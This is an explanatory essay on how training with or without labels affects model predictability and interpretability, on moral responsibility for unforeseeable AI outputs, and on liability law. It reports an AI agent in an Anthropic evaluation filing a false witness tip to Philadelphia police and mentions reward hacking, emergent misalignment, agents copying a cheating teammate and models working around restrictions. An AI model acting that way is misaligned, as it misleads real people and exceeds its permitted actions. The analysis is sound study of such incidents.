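Developers use labels to specify what they want a model to predict. A bank that trains a model on past loans, each labelled as repaid or not, has a target, an agreed way to count errors and a named outcome to explain to a customer. A bank that clusters its customers has none of these until someone decides what the clusters are for. Developers of a general-purpose representation may not know how it will be used when they train it, so they can't test it for every use. This may cause problems in practice. In the tests by Kauffmann and colleagues, models trained without class labels were generally less stable than a supervised baseline.

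The contrast between supervised and unsupervised learning is weaker for language models. Each next-word prediction can be checked against the actual next word, so a 1,000-word text provides about 1,000 targets, while a labelled photograph provides one. A lack of labels therefore can't explain why language models are opaque.

Labels also specify the answer but not the reason for it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin-cancer classifier, trained on labelled images, that relied heavily on the ink doctors had used to mark suspicious spots. The labels were correct, and so were many of the model's answers. Other kinds of training can also produce surprises despite a stated goal. Models trained on rewards have learned to earn them without doing the task, and emergent misalignment came from fine-tuning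 on chosen answers.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

The ink misled the classifier because ink predicted the diagnosis in the training data. D'Amour and colleagues described a different problem, which they called underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on ordinary tests but behave differently elsewhere. If a misleading cue were the only problem, identically trained models should all fail in the same way.

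One of their examples needs no neural network. In a standard model of an epidemic, each infected person infects β others per day at first and stays infectious for D days on average. Early on, cases grow at a daily rate of

β − 1/D

The rate is 0.2 both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2, so even a forecaster with the correct equations and accurate early case counts can't tell which epidemic is coming. But about 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic, and less than 5 per cent at the peak of the second.

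For image recognition, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard deep classifier, on the labelled ImageNet collection, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test pictures, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, average accuracy fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary pictures was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

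Two copies could also have the same accuracy but make different mistakes. On ordinary pictures from 113 classes, pairs of copies disagreed 24.5 per cent of the time. On ObjectNet, which shows objects from the same classes in unusual positions and settings, they disagreed 50.9 per cent of the time. Some of this increase was inevitable, because the copies got only about a quarter of the ObjectNet pictures right, and two wrong copies can give different answers. Copies of a larger classifier trained on far more pictures disagreed less often, but their rate still rose from 9.4 to 25.3 per cent.

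Simple models trained on labelled data had the same problem. The researchers built 1,000 linear models that predicted pressure inside the eye from people's genes. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so each model used a different representative of each group. The models did about equally well on British people like those in the training data, but their accuracy varied much more on people from other backgrounds.

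Another experiment combined both kinds of training. The researchers pretrained the language model BERT five times on unlabelled text, then fine-tuned each version 20 times on labelled examples to judge how similar two sentences were. All 100 models did this about equally well. But they differed widely in how closely their associations between occupations and gender matched US employment figures, with correlations ranging from 0.3 to 0.7. The random seeds used in pretraining and in fine-tuning both affected these associations, so the labels had not removed the differences left by the unlabelled stage.

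Later studies of random seeds don't show a clear advantage for either kind of training. In training without labels, the seed strongly affected disentanglement in small image models but barely changed language models' average scores. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing directly for the behaviour a particular use requires, which is easier when the developer knows the use in advance.

### Do separately trained networks end up alike?

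Unlabelled learning would be more predictable if separately trained networks arrived at similar representations, because developers could then expect a new model to resemble ones they had already studied. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this is happening. They proposed that as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, regardless of their training objective or whether they learn from pictures or text.

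Their main measure compares neighbours. For each item i, take the k items that each of two models represents as most similar to it. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

If two models each list ten neighbours for a photograph of a beach and six appear on both lists, that photograph scores 0.6. Among 78 image models, those that did well on more tasks shared more neighbours with one another. Better language models also resembled image models more closely when the researchers gave the image models pictures and the language models the captions. Huh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. In that experiment, self-supervised image models were closely compatible with supervised ones.

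Researchers have since challenged the claim in several ways. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that many similarity scores rise with a network's size even when there is no real similarity. One reason is that long representations can match by chance when there are few test items. Another is that researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, and deeper networks offer more pairs to choose from. A 24-layer network and a 32-layer one have 768 pairs, any of which could match by chance.

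To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. The correlation between a language model's ability and one common measure of overall similarity then fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them.

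*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* also describes the relationship between performance and similarity as limited to the neighbour measure. But You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, found the same relationship with another measure. They compared models by the shortest network of links connecting all the items, like the shortest set of roads joining every town in a country. The networks of more capable models had more links in common, so the convergence is not confined to small neighbourhoods. It weakened when the researchers also required the lengths of the links to match.

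The number of test items also affects the score. The original comparison of pictures and captions used only 1,024 pairs. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that in such a small collection, two models may pick the same neighbour for a photograph of a car because there are few other cars. With millions of pictures, the image model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. When the researchers compared each item's ten nearest neighbours (k = 10), the score fell from 0.135 on 1,024 pairs to 0.008 on 15 million. Pairs of models of the same type did not show this drop. Agreement between image and language models also held steady when the researchers counted the nearest 1 per cent of items instead of the nearest ten. This suggests that these models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

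Koepke and colleagues also found that newer language models no longer followed the original trend. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (November 2026) attributes this largely to poor captions. The correlation between a language model's score on a general knowledge test and its similarity to an image model was 0.66 with detailed captions written by people, compared with 0.26 on a collection with short automatic captions. Shortening the detailed captions to a tenth of their length reduced the correlation only to 0.59.

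Most of this dispute concerns comparisons between pictures and text, which are harder than comparing an image model trained with labels to one trained without them. Agreement is clearly higher within one type of data. In the November study, image models trained without labels scored 0.54 in their best-matching layers, which is far above chance, but nearly half of the ten nearest neighbours still differed.

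There is some evidence that models trained without labels are more consistent than models trained with them. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that two self-supervised image models with similar representations on one set of pictures are more likely to have similar representations on another set than two image classifiers are. This would help a developer apply findings about one model to another. It wouldn't explain either model, since two networks can represent the same images as similar for reasons nobody understands.

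### The same network trained both ways

The best evidence on what difference labels make comes from experiments that train the same network design with and without them. Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues (2021) did this with simple images in *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* The two networks had similar representations in their middle layers, but the representations diverged rapidly in the last few layers, which had adapted closely to the different objectives. An explanation of the middle layers might therefore apply to both kinds of training, but an explanation of the outputs probably would not.

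Luthra, Mishra and Galanti (2025) controlled the comparison even more tightly in *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*. They trained networks with and without labels, starting from the same weights and using the same pictures in the same order. Both kinds learned by contrast, giving two altered versions of one picture similar representations and pushing other pictures away. Without labels, training sometimes pushes two pictures of dogs apart, and the supervised version uses the labels to avoid this. With 1,000 equally common classes, only about one random pair in 1,000 shares a class, so the labels change very few comparisons.

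The researchers proved that the two networks' representations stay similar, especially when there are many classes, and experiments supported this. But the gap between the networks' weights could grow exponentially during training. Two networks can therefore represent pictures in much the same way even when their weights look unrelated. However, the researchers chose this supervised method because it was close to the unlabelled one, and other supervised objectives matched the unlabelled method less well.

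Similar representations may not be equally easy for people to understand. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested this with 377 online participants and six image models. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from each model. They then showed people pictures that strongly activated a feature, with the active regions highlighted, and asked them to click where they expected the same feature to appear in a new picture. They asked other people to describe the feature in words and measured how closely the descriptions agreed.

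| Model | Training | Location score (chance = 50) | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Class labels | 86.0 | 0.519 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | Self-supervised | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | Self-supervised | 71.0 | 0.433 |

Of these five models, which are about the same size, the one trained on class labels did best on both measures. The sixth, a smaller supervised model, scored 80.3 and 0.493. People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which came last on both measures, so a feature may be less clear than it seems.

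Colin and colleagues note that the models trained on captions also lagged behind, so they attribute the gap to the general style of pretraining that all four share rather than to the missing labels. That is possible, but captions are not class labels, so class labels themselves may still help. Models whose broad categories resembled people's also tended to have clearer features, and class labels are one way of teaching a model human categories. The models differed in their training data too, and the researchers may have favoured the supervised models by choosing the features that mattered most for recognising ImageNet classes.

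The strongest predictor of clarity was how tightly a feature's activity was concentrated in one part of a picture. DINOv3's training explicitly encourages this concentration, and the model scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2 on location without using any labels. Correlations across only six models are suggestive at best, but encouraging concentrated activity during training may make models trained without labels easier to interpret.

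Other measures favour self-supervised models. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021) found that the features these models learn explicitly contain object boundaries. *Language Model as Visual Explainer* (2024) reports that transformers (a common type of deep network) separated visual attributes better when their training was self-supervised than when it was supervised. The ranking depends on what researchers count as interpretable, and none of these studies shows that adding labels makes a deep network easy to interpret.

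### An answer for each task

Labels make little difference to how well developers can predict what training will produce. Developers can predict average scores well for both supervised and unsupervised models, but those scores are a poor guide to behaviour outside what the tests measure.

A classifier trained on labelled data is usually easier to predict than a language model, because it can only choose from a fixed list and developers can test it on examples with known answers, while a language model can write almost anything. This difference comes from the range of possible outputs and uses rather than from the lack of labels. Some models trained without labels are perfectly predictable. For example, anyone who knows the centres of a k-means clustering can work out which cluster a new customer will fall into.

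Missing labels matter most when someone tries to explain a single output, because they first have to choose what to explain. Language models are largely an exception, because every possible next word has its own probability. Asking why a model ranked "Austin" above "Sacramento" is as precise as asking why a classifier ranked "dog" above "cat".

How hard it is to explain a whole model depends mainly on the model's size and depth. Training with class labels may make an image model's features somewhat easier to recognise, but the evidence comes from a few models that also differed in other ways. A similar comparison would be hard to run for large language models because no labelled dataset covers the same range of skills as the text they learn from.

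## Can anyone be responsible for an output that nobody could foresee?

Developers can forecast a model's average score and still be surprised by what it does for one user. If an unexpected output injures someone, that person will usually want to know who is to blame. Some philosophers argue that nobody is to blame when certain machines cause harm.

"Responsible" has several meanings. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a handbook on AI, describes a scientist who drops a glass tube of poison and kills her colleagues. If she stumbled because a fly got in her eye, she caused the deaths, but few people would blame her. If she dropped the tube on purpose, she is morally responsible, which means others would be justified in blaming or punishing her. Her job also gives her duties, such as checking the tubes for cracks, and people can blame her for neglecting them.

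The dispute about AI concerns moral responsibility, since nobody seriously doubts that developers help cause what their models do or that they have duties as developers. A responsibility gap exists when someone suffers harm and nobody meets the conditions for being morally responsible for it.

### Matthias's argument

The term comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. His argument runs roughly as follows.

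1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control, meaning that they could freely choose among suitable alternatives.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine can't predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
3. So nobody can justly be blamed for what the machine does in that situation.

Matthias thinks the operating manual determines who is responsible for what an ordinary machine does. The manual describes what the machine will do, which gives the operator control. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns down the house is responsible for the fire, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user would expect that.

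A learning machine has no such manual. Matthias describes an office tower whose elevators learn from the building's traffic. If there is a week-long conference on floor 34, they should learn to wait there when idle, and to stop doing so afterwards. Suppose the system leaves an executive waiting on that floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually reach their minimum. But a system that learns by trial and error must make some errors, and the manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this one.

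Simpler machines can't do the same jobs, so Matthias doubts that society will give up such machines, and he expects the gap to widen. He concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevators without a proper warning about their dangers. Many of his critics think this is the main point, though he calls it "a different point".

### Machines that stop learning

Matthias's argument relies on two facts. Nobody can tell from a network's weights what it has learned, and some machines go on learning after their makers have sold them. The argument doesn't depend on missing labels. When Matthias explains neural networks, he describes supervised learning, in which training reduces the difference between the actual and the expected output, and the elevators learn from rewards.

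Makers have a better excuse for an unforeseen output if their system keeps learning after it is sold. If an elevator system changes every night, last month's safety test was a test of a different system. Companies usually fix a language model's weights before releasing it, so they can test the exact model that customers will use, as often as they like. The developer can then say only that it was impossible to test every input, which is a weaker excuse because the developer decided how much testing was enough.

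Even with fixed weights, an agent that keeps notes or reads other agents' messages can act differently from one day to the next, as Vaid's agents did after seeing a teammate cheat. A company could also let a model's weights keep changing in use. This would bring back the elevator problem, although the company would have chosen to let the weights change.

Another of Matthias's examples is closer to a model with fixed weights. A program looks for lung cancer in places that have no experienced pathologist, and its designers have made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. Matthias says the programmer isn't to blame if a healthy patient gets a false alarm, provided that everyone knew the program's limits beforehand. But the designers foresaw this kind of error and judged it to be worth the risk, so any defence they offer has to rest on that judgement rather than on ignorance.

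### Weapons and the four gaps

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in his 2007 article "Killer Robots". Suppose a weapon that selects its own targets kills soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers did not choose those targets and may have warned that the weapon could make mistakes. The commanding officer sent it into battle but did not choose the targets either. Punishing the weapon would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for such deaths, and concludes that armies should not use these weapons. Matthias, by contrast, expects people to keep using learning machines and wants morality and law to adapt.

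Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that people were using the term "responsibility gap" for four separate problems.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who meets the conditions for blame | A robot injures a child in a way that no careful maker or owner would have expected |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own actions to others | A doctor follows a model's advice and can't tell the patient why it was good advice |
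| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a public decision to citizens | A benefits office can't say why its software picked out a family for investigation |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duties and act on them to prevent harm | An engineer assumes that another team is checking what an agent does |

Matthias and Sparrow are mainly concerned with the culpability gap. Better prediction might narrow it, but would not help the doctor or the benefits office, who need an explanation. The engineer's problem arises before anyone is hurt, and a manager could solve it by assigning the job clearly. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore doubt that any single technical or legal fix could close all four gaps.

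### Tracing responsibility back

Most critics of Matthias accept that nobody controls a learning machine at the moment it does harm, but they deny that this removes responsibility. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* compares the user of such a machine to a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver could do nothing during the seizure, but he is responsible because he knew that one might happen, weighed that risk against his wish to drive, and got into the car. Similarly, an officer who gives a child soldier a gun is responsible if the child shoots civilians, although the officer did not aim it.

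This seems right, and it means that a person can be responsible for a harm without having control when it happens. But responsibility still requires knowledge. A driver who has a first seizure, with no earlier symptoms, made no bad decision that led to the accident. The chapter accepts this and allows that a responsibility gap could remain where the consequences of using AI are truly unforeseeable.

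Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025), objects that tracing fails for a truly autonomous robot, because its decisions no longer have a causal link to its makers. Even a company run by saints, he writes, would have no say in what such a robot did after its release. But he uses "autonomous" in a strict sense that resembles having free will, and he says nobody has yet built such a robot. A language model's probabilities follow from its weights and its input, and its developers produced the weights. His argument therefore doesn't excuse today's developers, whatever it shows about future robots.

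A more serious difficulty is that taking a risk is often reasonable. Every driver knows an accident is possible, and we don't blame careful drivers for every accident they are involved in. Suppose a hospital introduces a diagnostic model after testing it thoroughly, the model saves hundreds of lives, and it then misses one cancer. Tracing leads back to the people who approved the model, but they decided well. They should have to explain their decision to the patient's family, and perhaps the hospital should pay compensation, but it is much less clear that anyone deserves blame.

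Tracing also leaves open whose decision matters most. According to the handbook chapter, the most obvious culprit is the user, such as the occupant of a self-driving car. This is plausible when the user is a commander with expert advisers. But an ordinary car owner knows only that crashes happen, while the manufacturer may have records showing that its cars have trouble detecting cyclists at dusk. If responsibility depends on knowledge, the manufacturer should usually bear more of it than the owner.

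### Foreseeing a kind of harm

Anyone can predict that self-driving cars will sometimes hit cyclists, even though nobody can predict which cyclist a car will hit, or when. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that predicting the general risk is enough to meet the knowledge condition for responsibility. Users who have never thought about the risk are responsible too, because they should have. Courts similarly distinguish a kind of harm from the exact way it happens.

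The distinction weakens the elevator example. Suppose the system estimates the number of calls per day from each floor. Every night, it sets the new estimate to 90 per cent of the old one plus 10 per cent of that day's calls, then parks idle elevators at the floor with the highest estimate. The ground floor gets 100 calls a day and floor 34 normally gets 10. A conference raises the figure for floor 34 to 300. The estimate for that floor rises to 39 after one day, then to 65, 89 and 110. Idle elevators therefore stay on the ground floor for the first four days, and conference guests on floor 34 have to wait for them.

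Any engineer who understands the rule can foresee several days of poor service after a sudden change in traffic, even though the manufacturer can't know when a building will hold a conference or who will miss a meeting as a result. The manufacturer could warn the building's managers about this, or give them a switch that sends elevators to a chosen floor.

Matthias anticipates part of this reply. He accepts that makers can make statistical predictions, for example that 97 per cent of elevators will perform within 1 per cent of their best. He thinks such predictions are no use for assigning responsibility, because they can't guarantee that a given machine won't fail. That is true, but people rarely have such guarantees. A surgeon who knows that an operation kills one patient in a hundred can't say which one will die, but still has to decide whether to recommend the operation and what to tell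 each patient.

The harder problem is how to describe the kind of harm. Every harm is foreseeable if described broadly enough ("something will go wrong"), and none is if described narrowly enough ("this executive will miss this meeting"). One way to choose a description is to ask what precaution a developer could have taken after predicting the harm in those terms. A developer who predicts that "something will go wrong" can take no precaution short of cancelling the project, but one who predicts that "service will be poor after a sudden change in traffic" can add a switch. Describing the harm just specifically enough to identify a practical precaution seems fair to both sides, although people will still disagree about borderline cases.

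Some kinds of harm were unforeseeable even at this level. Before 2025, emergent misalignment was probably one of them. If a model trained to write insecure code had encouraged a user to commit violence then, that encouragement would have been a good candidate for a responsibility gap. After researchers published their results, developers' ignorance of the risk became harder to excuse. Developers can learn to expect a kind of harm after it first surprises them, but individual outputs will continue to surprise them.

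### Accepting responsibility in advance

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens propose that a person could accept responsibility for a machine beforehand. A general might agree, as a condition of taking command, to answer for everything an autonomous weapon does. Maximilian Kiener argues that someone can also take responsibility after the event. Both ideas resemble guaranteeing another person's loan. If the borrower doesn't pay, the guarantor owes the money despite having done nothing wrong.

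However, a person cannot take on blame by making a promise, as they can a debt. The general can promise to explain, apologise, resign or accept punishment, but no promise can turn a blameless decision into a bad one. If the weapon does something that no careful person would have expected, resentment towards the general still seems misplaced, and the injured family might reasonably think the army had offered them a scapegoat.

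The proposal works better as a way to make people careful. Champagne argues that the pressure must come before release, and that companies will put safety first only if they publicly accept real consequences for bad outcomes. But a junior employee with no power to delay a release could accept responsibility for everything without making anyone safer. The person who signs should have seen the test results and be able to stop the project. Tracing will often identify that same person anyway.

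### Sharing the blame

Many people work on a large model, and sometimes too many of them are responsible for what it does. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had not fitted lights that might have alerted the captain. No single person was responsible for the whole disaster, but several were responsible for parts of it, and investigators found it hard to divide the blame among them.

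A related problem arises when someone is clearly at fault but nobody can find them. The chapter's example is a person who steps in chewing gum long after whoever dropped it has left. Something similar can happen when a model's harmful behavior comes from one of many training datasets and the company has not recorded who approved them.

If everyone involved did their job with reasonable care, there is no individual blame to share. The organisation might still be at fault, because careful people can work within bad procedures. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff had noticed warning signs, but the people handling a later problem did not know how important those signs were. An outsider can conclude that the company should have had a way to pass on this information without deciding which employee should have done so.

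### Is there a gap, and would it matter?

Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. He separates responsibility into several practices, such as asking for reasons and imposing sanctions, and argues that people can hold an AI system itself to account by correcting its bad behaviour. Developers can retrain a model that gives dangerous advice, and this may protect the next user. But retraining a model is closer to repairing a car than to blaming a driver, so a user who has already been injured still has nobody to hold responsible.

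In a more conventional answer to Sparrow, Johannes Himmelreich argues that a commander can have the relevant kind of control over whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm, even without choosing each target. If the weapon kills civilians only when the commander deploys it, and the commander could have kept it back, the deaths depend on the commander's decision. The argument works well when the commander knows the danger. If the danger was unknowable, then by Himmelreich's argument the commander still had the control that Matthias thought was missing, but lacked the knowledge.

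Peter Königs accepts that gaps may occur but argues that "we need not be too concerned about them". If anyone was careless, reckless or malicious, that person is to blame in the usual way, so a gap can arise only where everyone behaved well. Such cases don't remove anybody's reason to be careful. Champagne replies that this is a contradiction, because he thinks a gap in responsibility is a problem by definition. He compares it to a calamity, which has to trouble somebody to count as one, unlike a hurricane, which may trouble nobody if it is far out at sea.

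Whether a gap is harmful depends on what blame would have achieved, not on definitions. The handbook chapter considers two purposes of blame. One is to prevent a repetition, which an engineer may be able to do by repairing the system, without anyone being punished. The other is to show that the victim mattered, which can be done in other ways, including a funeral. Gaps also existed before AI. Matthias describes a technician who loses a remotely controlled vehicle on Mars because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost.

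Champagne's argument about evidence is better. People usually infer that a manufacturer was negligent from the harm its product did. If a careful developer's model can do the same harm as a careless one's, the harm no longer shows whether the developer was careful. Königs is right that the careless developer deserves blame, but blame encourages care only if someone can tell careful developers from careless ones. That requires records of what each developer tested, what the tests found and who decided to go ahead.

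### What prediction and explanation contribute

Prediction matters for responsibility because it affects what people should have known beforehand. A company might find that its model recommends a dangerous drug dose once in 50,000 answers, without being able to explain any of the dangerous ones. The company knows enough to be responsible for releasing the model to patients, because at 100,000 answers a day it should expect about two dangerous ones.

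Explanation matters afterwards, when people look for the cause. Finding the cause does not by itself show that anyone was at fault. Nobody could have foreseen the van that blocked the delivery robot's camera, for example. But an explanation can also reveal a problem that someone could have predicted. Suppose a hospital had used the X-ray classifier that relied on printed text. Discovering this flaw would have made the classifier's developers look more responsible, because they could have found it with little effort before release by scoring each source of images separately.

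The injured person needs more than a causal account. On Matthias's definition, being responsible for an action includes being able to explain one's intentions and beliefs when asked. A perfect diagram of the features inside a model could show why it recommended a dangerous dose, but not why the company thought the model was ready or why nobody checked the doses. Only people can explain that to the patient, and they can do so even if nobody can explain the model.

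### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026, an AI model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a real unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent example tasks and perform them on randomly selected webpages. One page was on a police site that collects information about murders. The model filled in the tip form as if it were a witness, writing "I recall seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page did not describe the killer.

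The police's software marked the tip as spam, and nobody read it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own records on 28 September. The company told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent the tip. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

Matthias's argument partly fits this case, because probably nobody at Anthropic could have predicted that the model would visit this page and invent this witness. But the company had chosen the task, the random pages and the connection to the live internet, and it could have changed any of them, whereas the elevator in Matthias's example went on learning in someone else's building.

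Tracing therefore leads to the design of the test. Anthropic's instructions had barred the model from buying things, opening or logging in to accounts, giving personal data and making "destructive" submissions, but they "did not rule out form submissions", as the company acknowledged in a passage that Bot Mutiny quotes. Anthropic also thinks clearer limits on targets and permitted actions might have prevented some of the failures it disclosed that day, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. It adds that users give models vague tasks every day, so better instructions can't be the only protection.

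The general kind of harm was much easier to foresee than the specific output, a false murder tip. An agent that invents tasks for webpages will fill in forms, and some forms go to people who act on them. Suppose one page in 10,000 has a form for reporting something to the authorities. An agent that visits 50,000 random pages then has a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. Anyone who expected the agent to send false information to a real organisation could also see an obvious precaution, which was to block it from submitting forms. The instructions banned "destructive" submissions, which indicates that the people who wrote them had already thought about harmful ones.

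There may have been earlier warnings. Novaknown relays reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form, one of them in May, before the false tip. This shows that the agents' form submissions were already a problem, but not that anyone at the company had noticed. O'Reilly's *whistle blowing models* describes how Anthropic had also reported that its models sometimes tried to contact the police in experiments. That is weaker evidence, because those models were responding to requests that might be illegal, whereas the model that sent the false tip was apparently making up an example.

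Several groups could share the responsibility, including the people who trained the model, wrote its instructions and monitored the test. Outsiders can't tell how much belongs to each group, but they can hold the company responsible without knowing this. Anthropic published the incident, ended the test and said it was changing its training. This resembles what Kiener calls taking responsibility after the event, although a company can disclose a mistake without accepting blame for it.

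The outcome gives some support to the view that a gap would be harmless. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact", and this tip misled no detective. But that was because of the police's spam filter. The same test could have sent the same tip to a force with a worse filter, and the decision to run the test would have been no better or worse.

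The company's explanation is also incomplete. Fortune quotes its view that most of the incidents were forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. That does not fit the false tip well, since the model faced no restriction. Anthropic's more specific account, quoted by Novaknown, is that the model seems to have been producing example content for its task. This plausibly explains the model's behaviour, but not why the test ran on real websites or why nobody noticed the tip for ten weeks.

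Unpredictability does least to excuse the delay. Anthropic had a record of the tip from the start, and someone could have found it by looking, without a theory of how the model worked. Novaknown reports that the company began reviewing old tests in July, starting with cybersecurity tests and leaving those it considered less risky until last. That order was defensible if the company could not review everything at once. It is harder to defend running the test without checks that would have caught the tip sooner. By 28 September the company knew what had happened, but it took another nine days to tell the police. Anthropic says that it told them as soon as its technical review was complete. Whether or not that was a good reason to wait, people who knew about the tip made the decision.

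## How does the law treat outputs that developers did not foresee?

A court can order a company to pay for an injury without deciding whether anyone there deserves moral blame, so an injured person can be compensated even when there is a responsibility gap. But that person has to win a lawsuit first, which can be harder when the model is unpredictable or opaque.

Suppose a woman takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. She asks a chatbot whether she can also take ibuprofen for her back pain, and it wrongly tells her the combination is safe. Taking both drugs raises the risk of bleeding, and she ends up in hospital with a bleeding stomach. The chatbot had given the correct warning in nearly all the company's tests, and its engineers can't explain why it failed this time.

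### Three kinds of claim

In a negligence claim, the patient must prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused harm of a foreseeable kind. American judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. A defendant is careless if it leaves out a precaution for which

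B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose the chatbot answers ten million questions about medicines a year, one answer in 100,000 injures someone, and the average injury costs $40,000. The expected loss is 100 × $40,000, or $4 million a year. If the company could have prevented nearly all of it by checking such answers against a drug database for $1 million a year, it was careless not to.

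P is the probability of this kind of error in general, so unpredictability would help the company only if the kind of harm was unexpected.

The patient's main difficulty is evidence. The company holds the records of what it tested and knew. She doesn't have to explain how the network works, but she must show that the missing precaution would probably have prevented her injury. If the company kept that version of the model, experts could ask it her question a thousand times, with and without the database check.

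Tech Policy Press' *From Dolls to Downloads* sorts product liability claims into manufacturing defects, design defects and missing warnings. It notes that manufacturers can be liable for negligence or strictly liable, meaning liable without proof that they were careless. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a crack in one bottle. This category fits chatbots poorly, because all of a chatbot's users normally get the same weights.

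Courts use two main tests to decide whether a design is defective. One compares the product with what an ordinary customer would expect. The plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI* rely on this test, according to the law journal post *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Under it, unpredictability can count against the company, since a customer who usually gets sound warnings has no reason to expect a dangerous answer. The other test weighs the design's risks against its benefits, and the patient would usually have to point to a safer design, such as one with the database check. Unpredictability helps the company most if the patient claims it failed to warn her. In California, manufacturers have to warn only about risks that they knew of or could have discovered with the science of the time.

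Opacity is less of a problem for the patient here than in a negligence claim, because she can rely on what the chatbot did and doesn't have to prove what anyone at the company knew. It is still a problem if the court wants to know how often the chatbot makes such mistakes, because the company may be the only one with that figure.

A third kind of strict liability requires no defect. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite usually has to pay for the damage, however careful they were. Under this rule, it wouldn't matter that the company didn't foresee the chatbot's advice, and the patient would only have to prove that the advice caused her bleeding. Her doctors could help with that, and nobody would need to look inside the model. But courts have reserved this rule for unusually dangerous activities that few people engage in, so it probably doesn't cover ordinary chatbots.

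Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor sued OpenAI in California. He alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs.

### California rules out one defence

Under California Civil Code section 1714.46 (originally Assembly Bill 316), in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not assert "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". These defendants may still raise any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and present evidence that someone else was partly at fault. The statute's definition of AI covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs, so it applies whether or not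 a model learned from labels.

LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records final votes on the bill of 38 to 0 in the Senate and 78 to 0 in the Assembly. In her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, the bill's sponsor, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, cited cases in which AI had "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide".

Under the statute, the company in the warfarin case could not avoid responsibility by arguing that the model had acted by itself. It could still argue that something other than the ibuprofen caused the bleeding, that the patient's doctor should have warned her, or that no reasonable company would have expected this kind of harm. The last argument is weak here, because it is widely known that chatbots sometimes give bad medical advice.

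AB 316 gives the patient no new right to compensation, and she must still prove every part of her claim. It may also be hard to apply in some cases. Suppose the company's expert testifies that the answer came from an unlucky random choice of words that no design could have ruled out. A judge would have to decide whether this was evidence about causation, as the company would argue, or the forbidden defence in technical language, as the patient would argue.

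### The new European product rules

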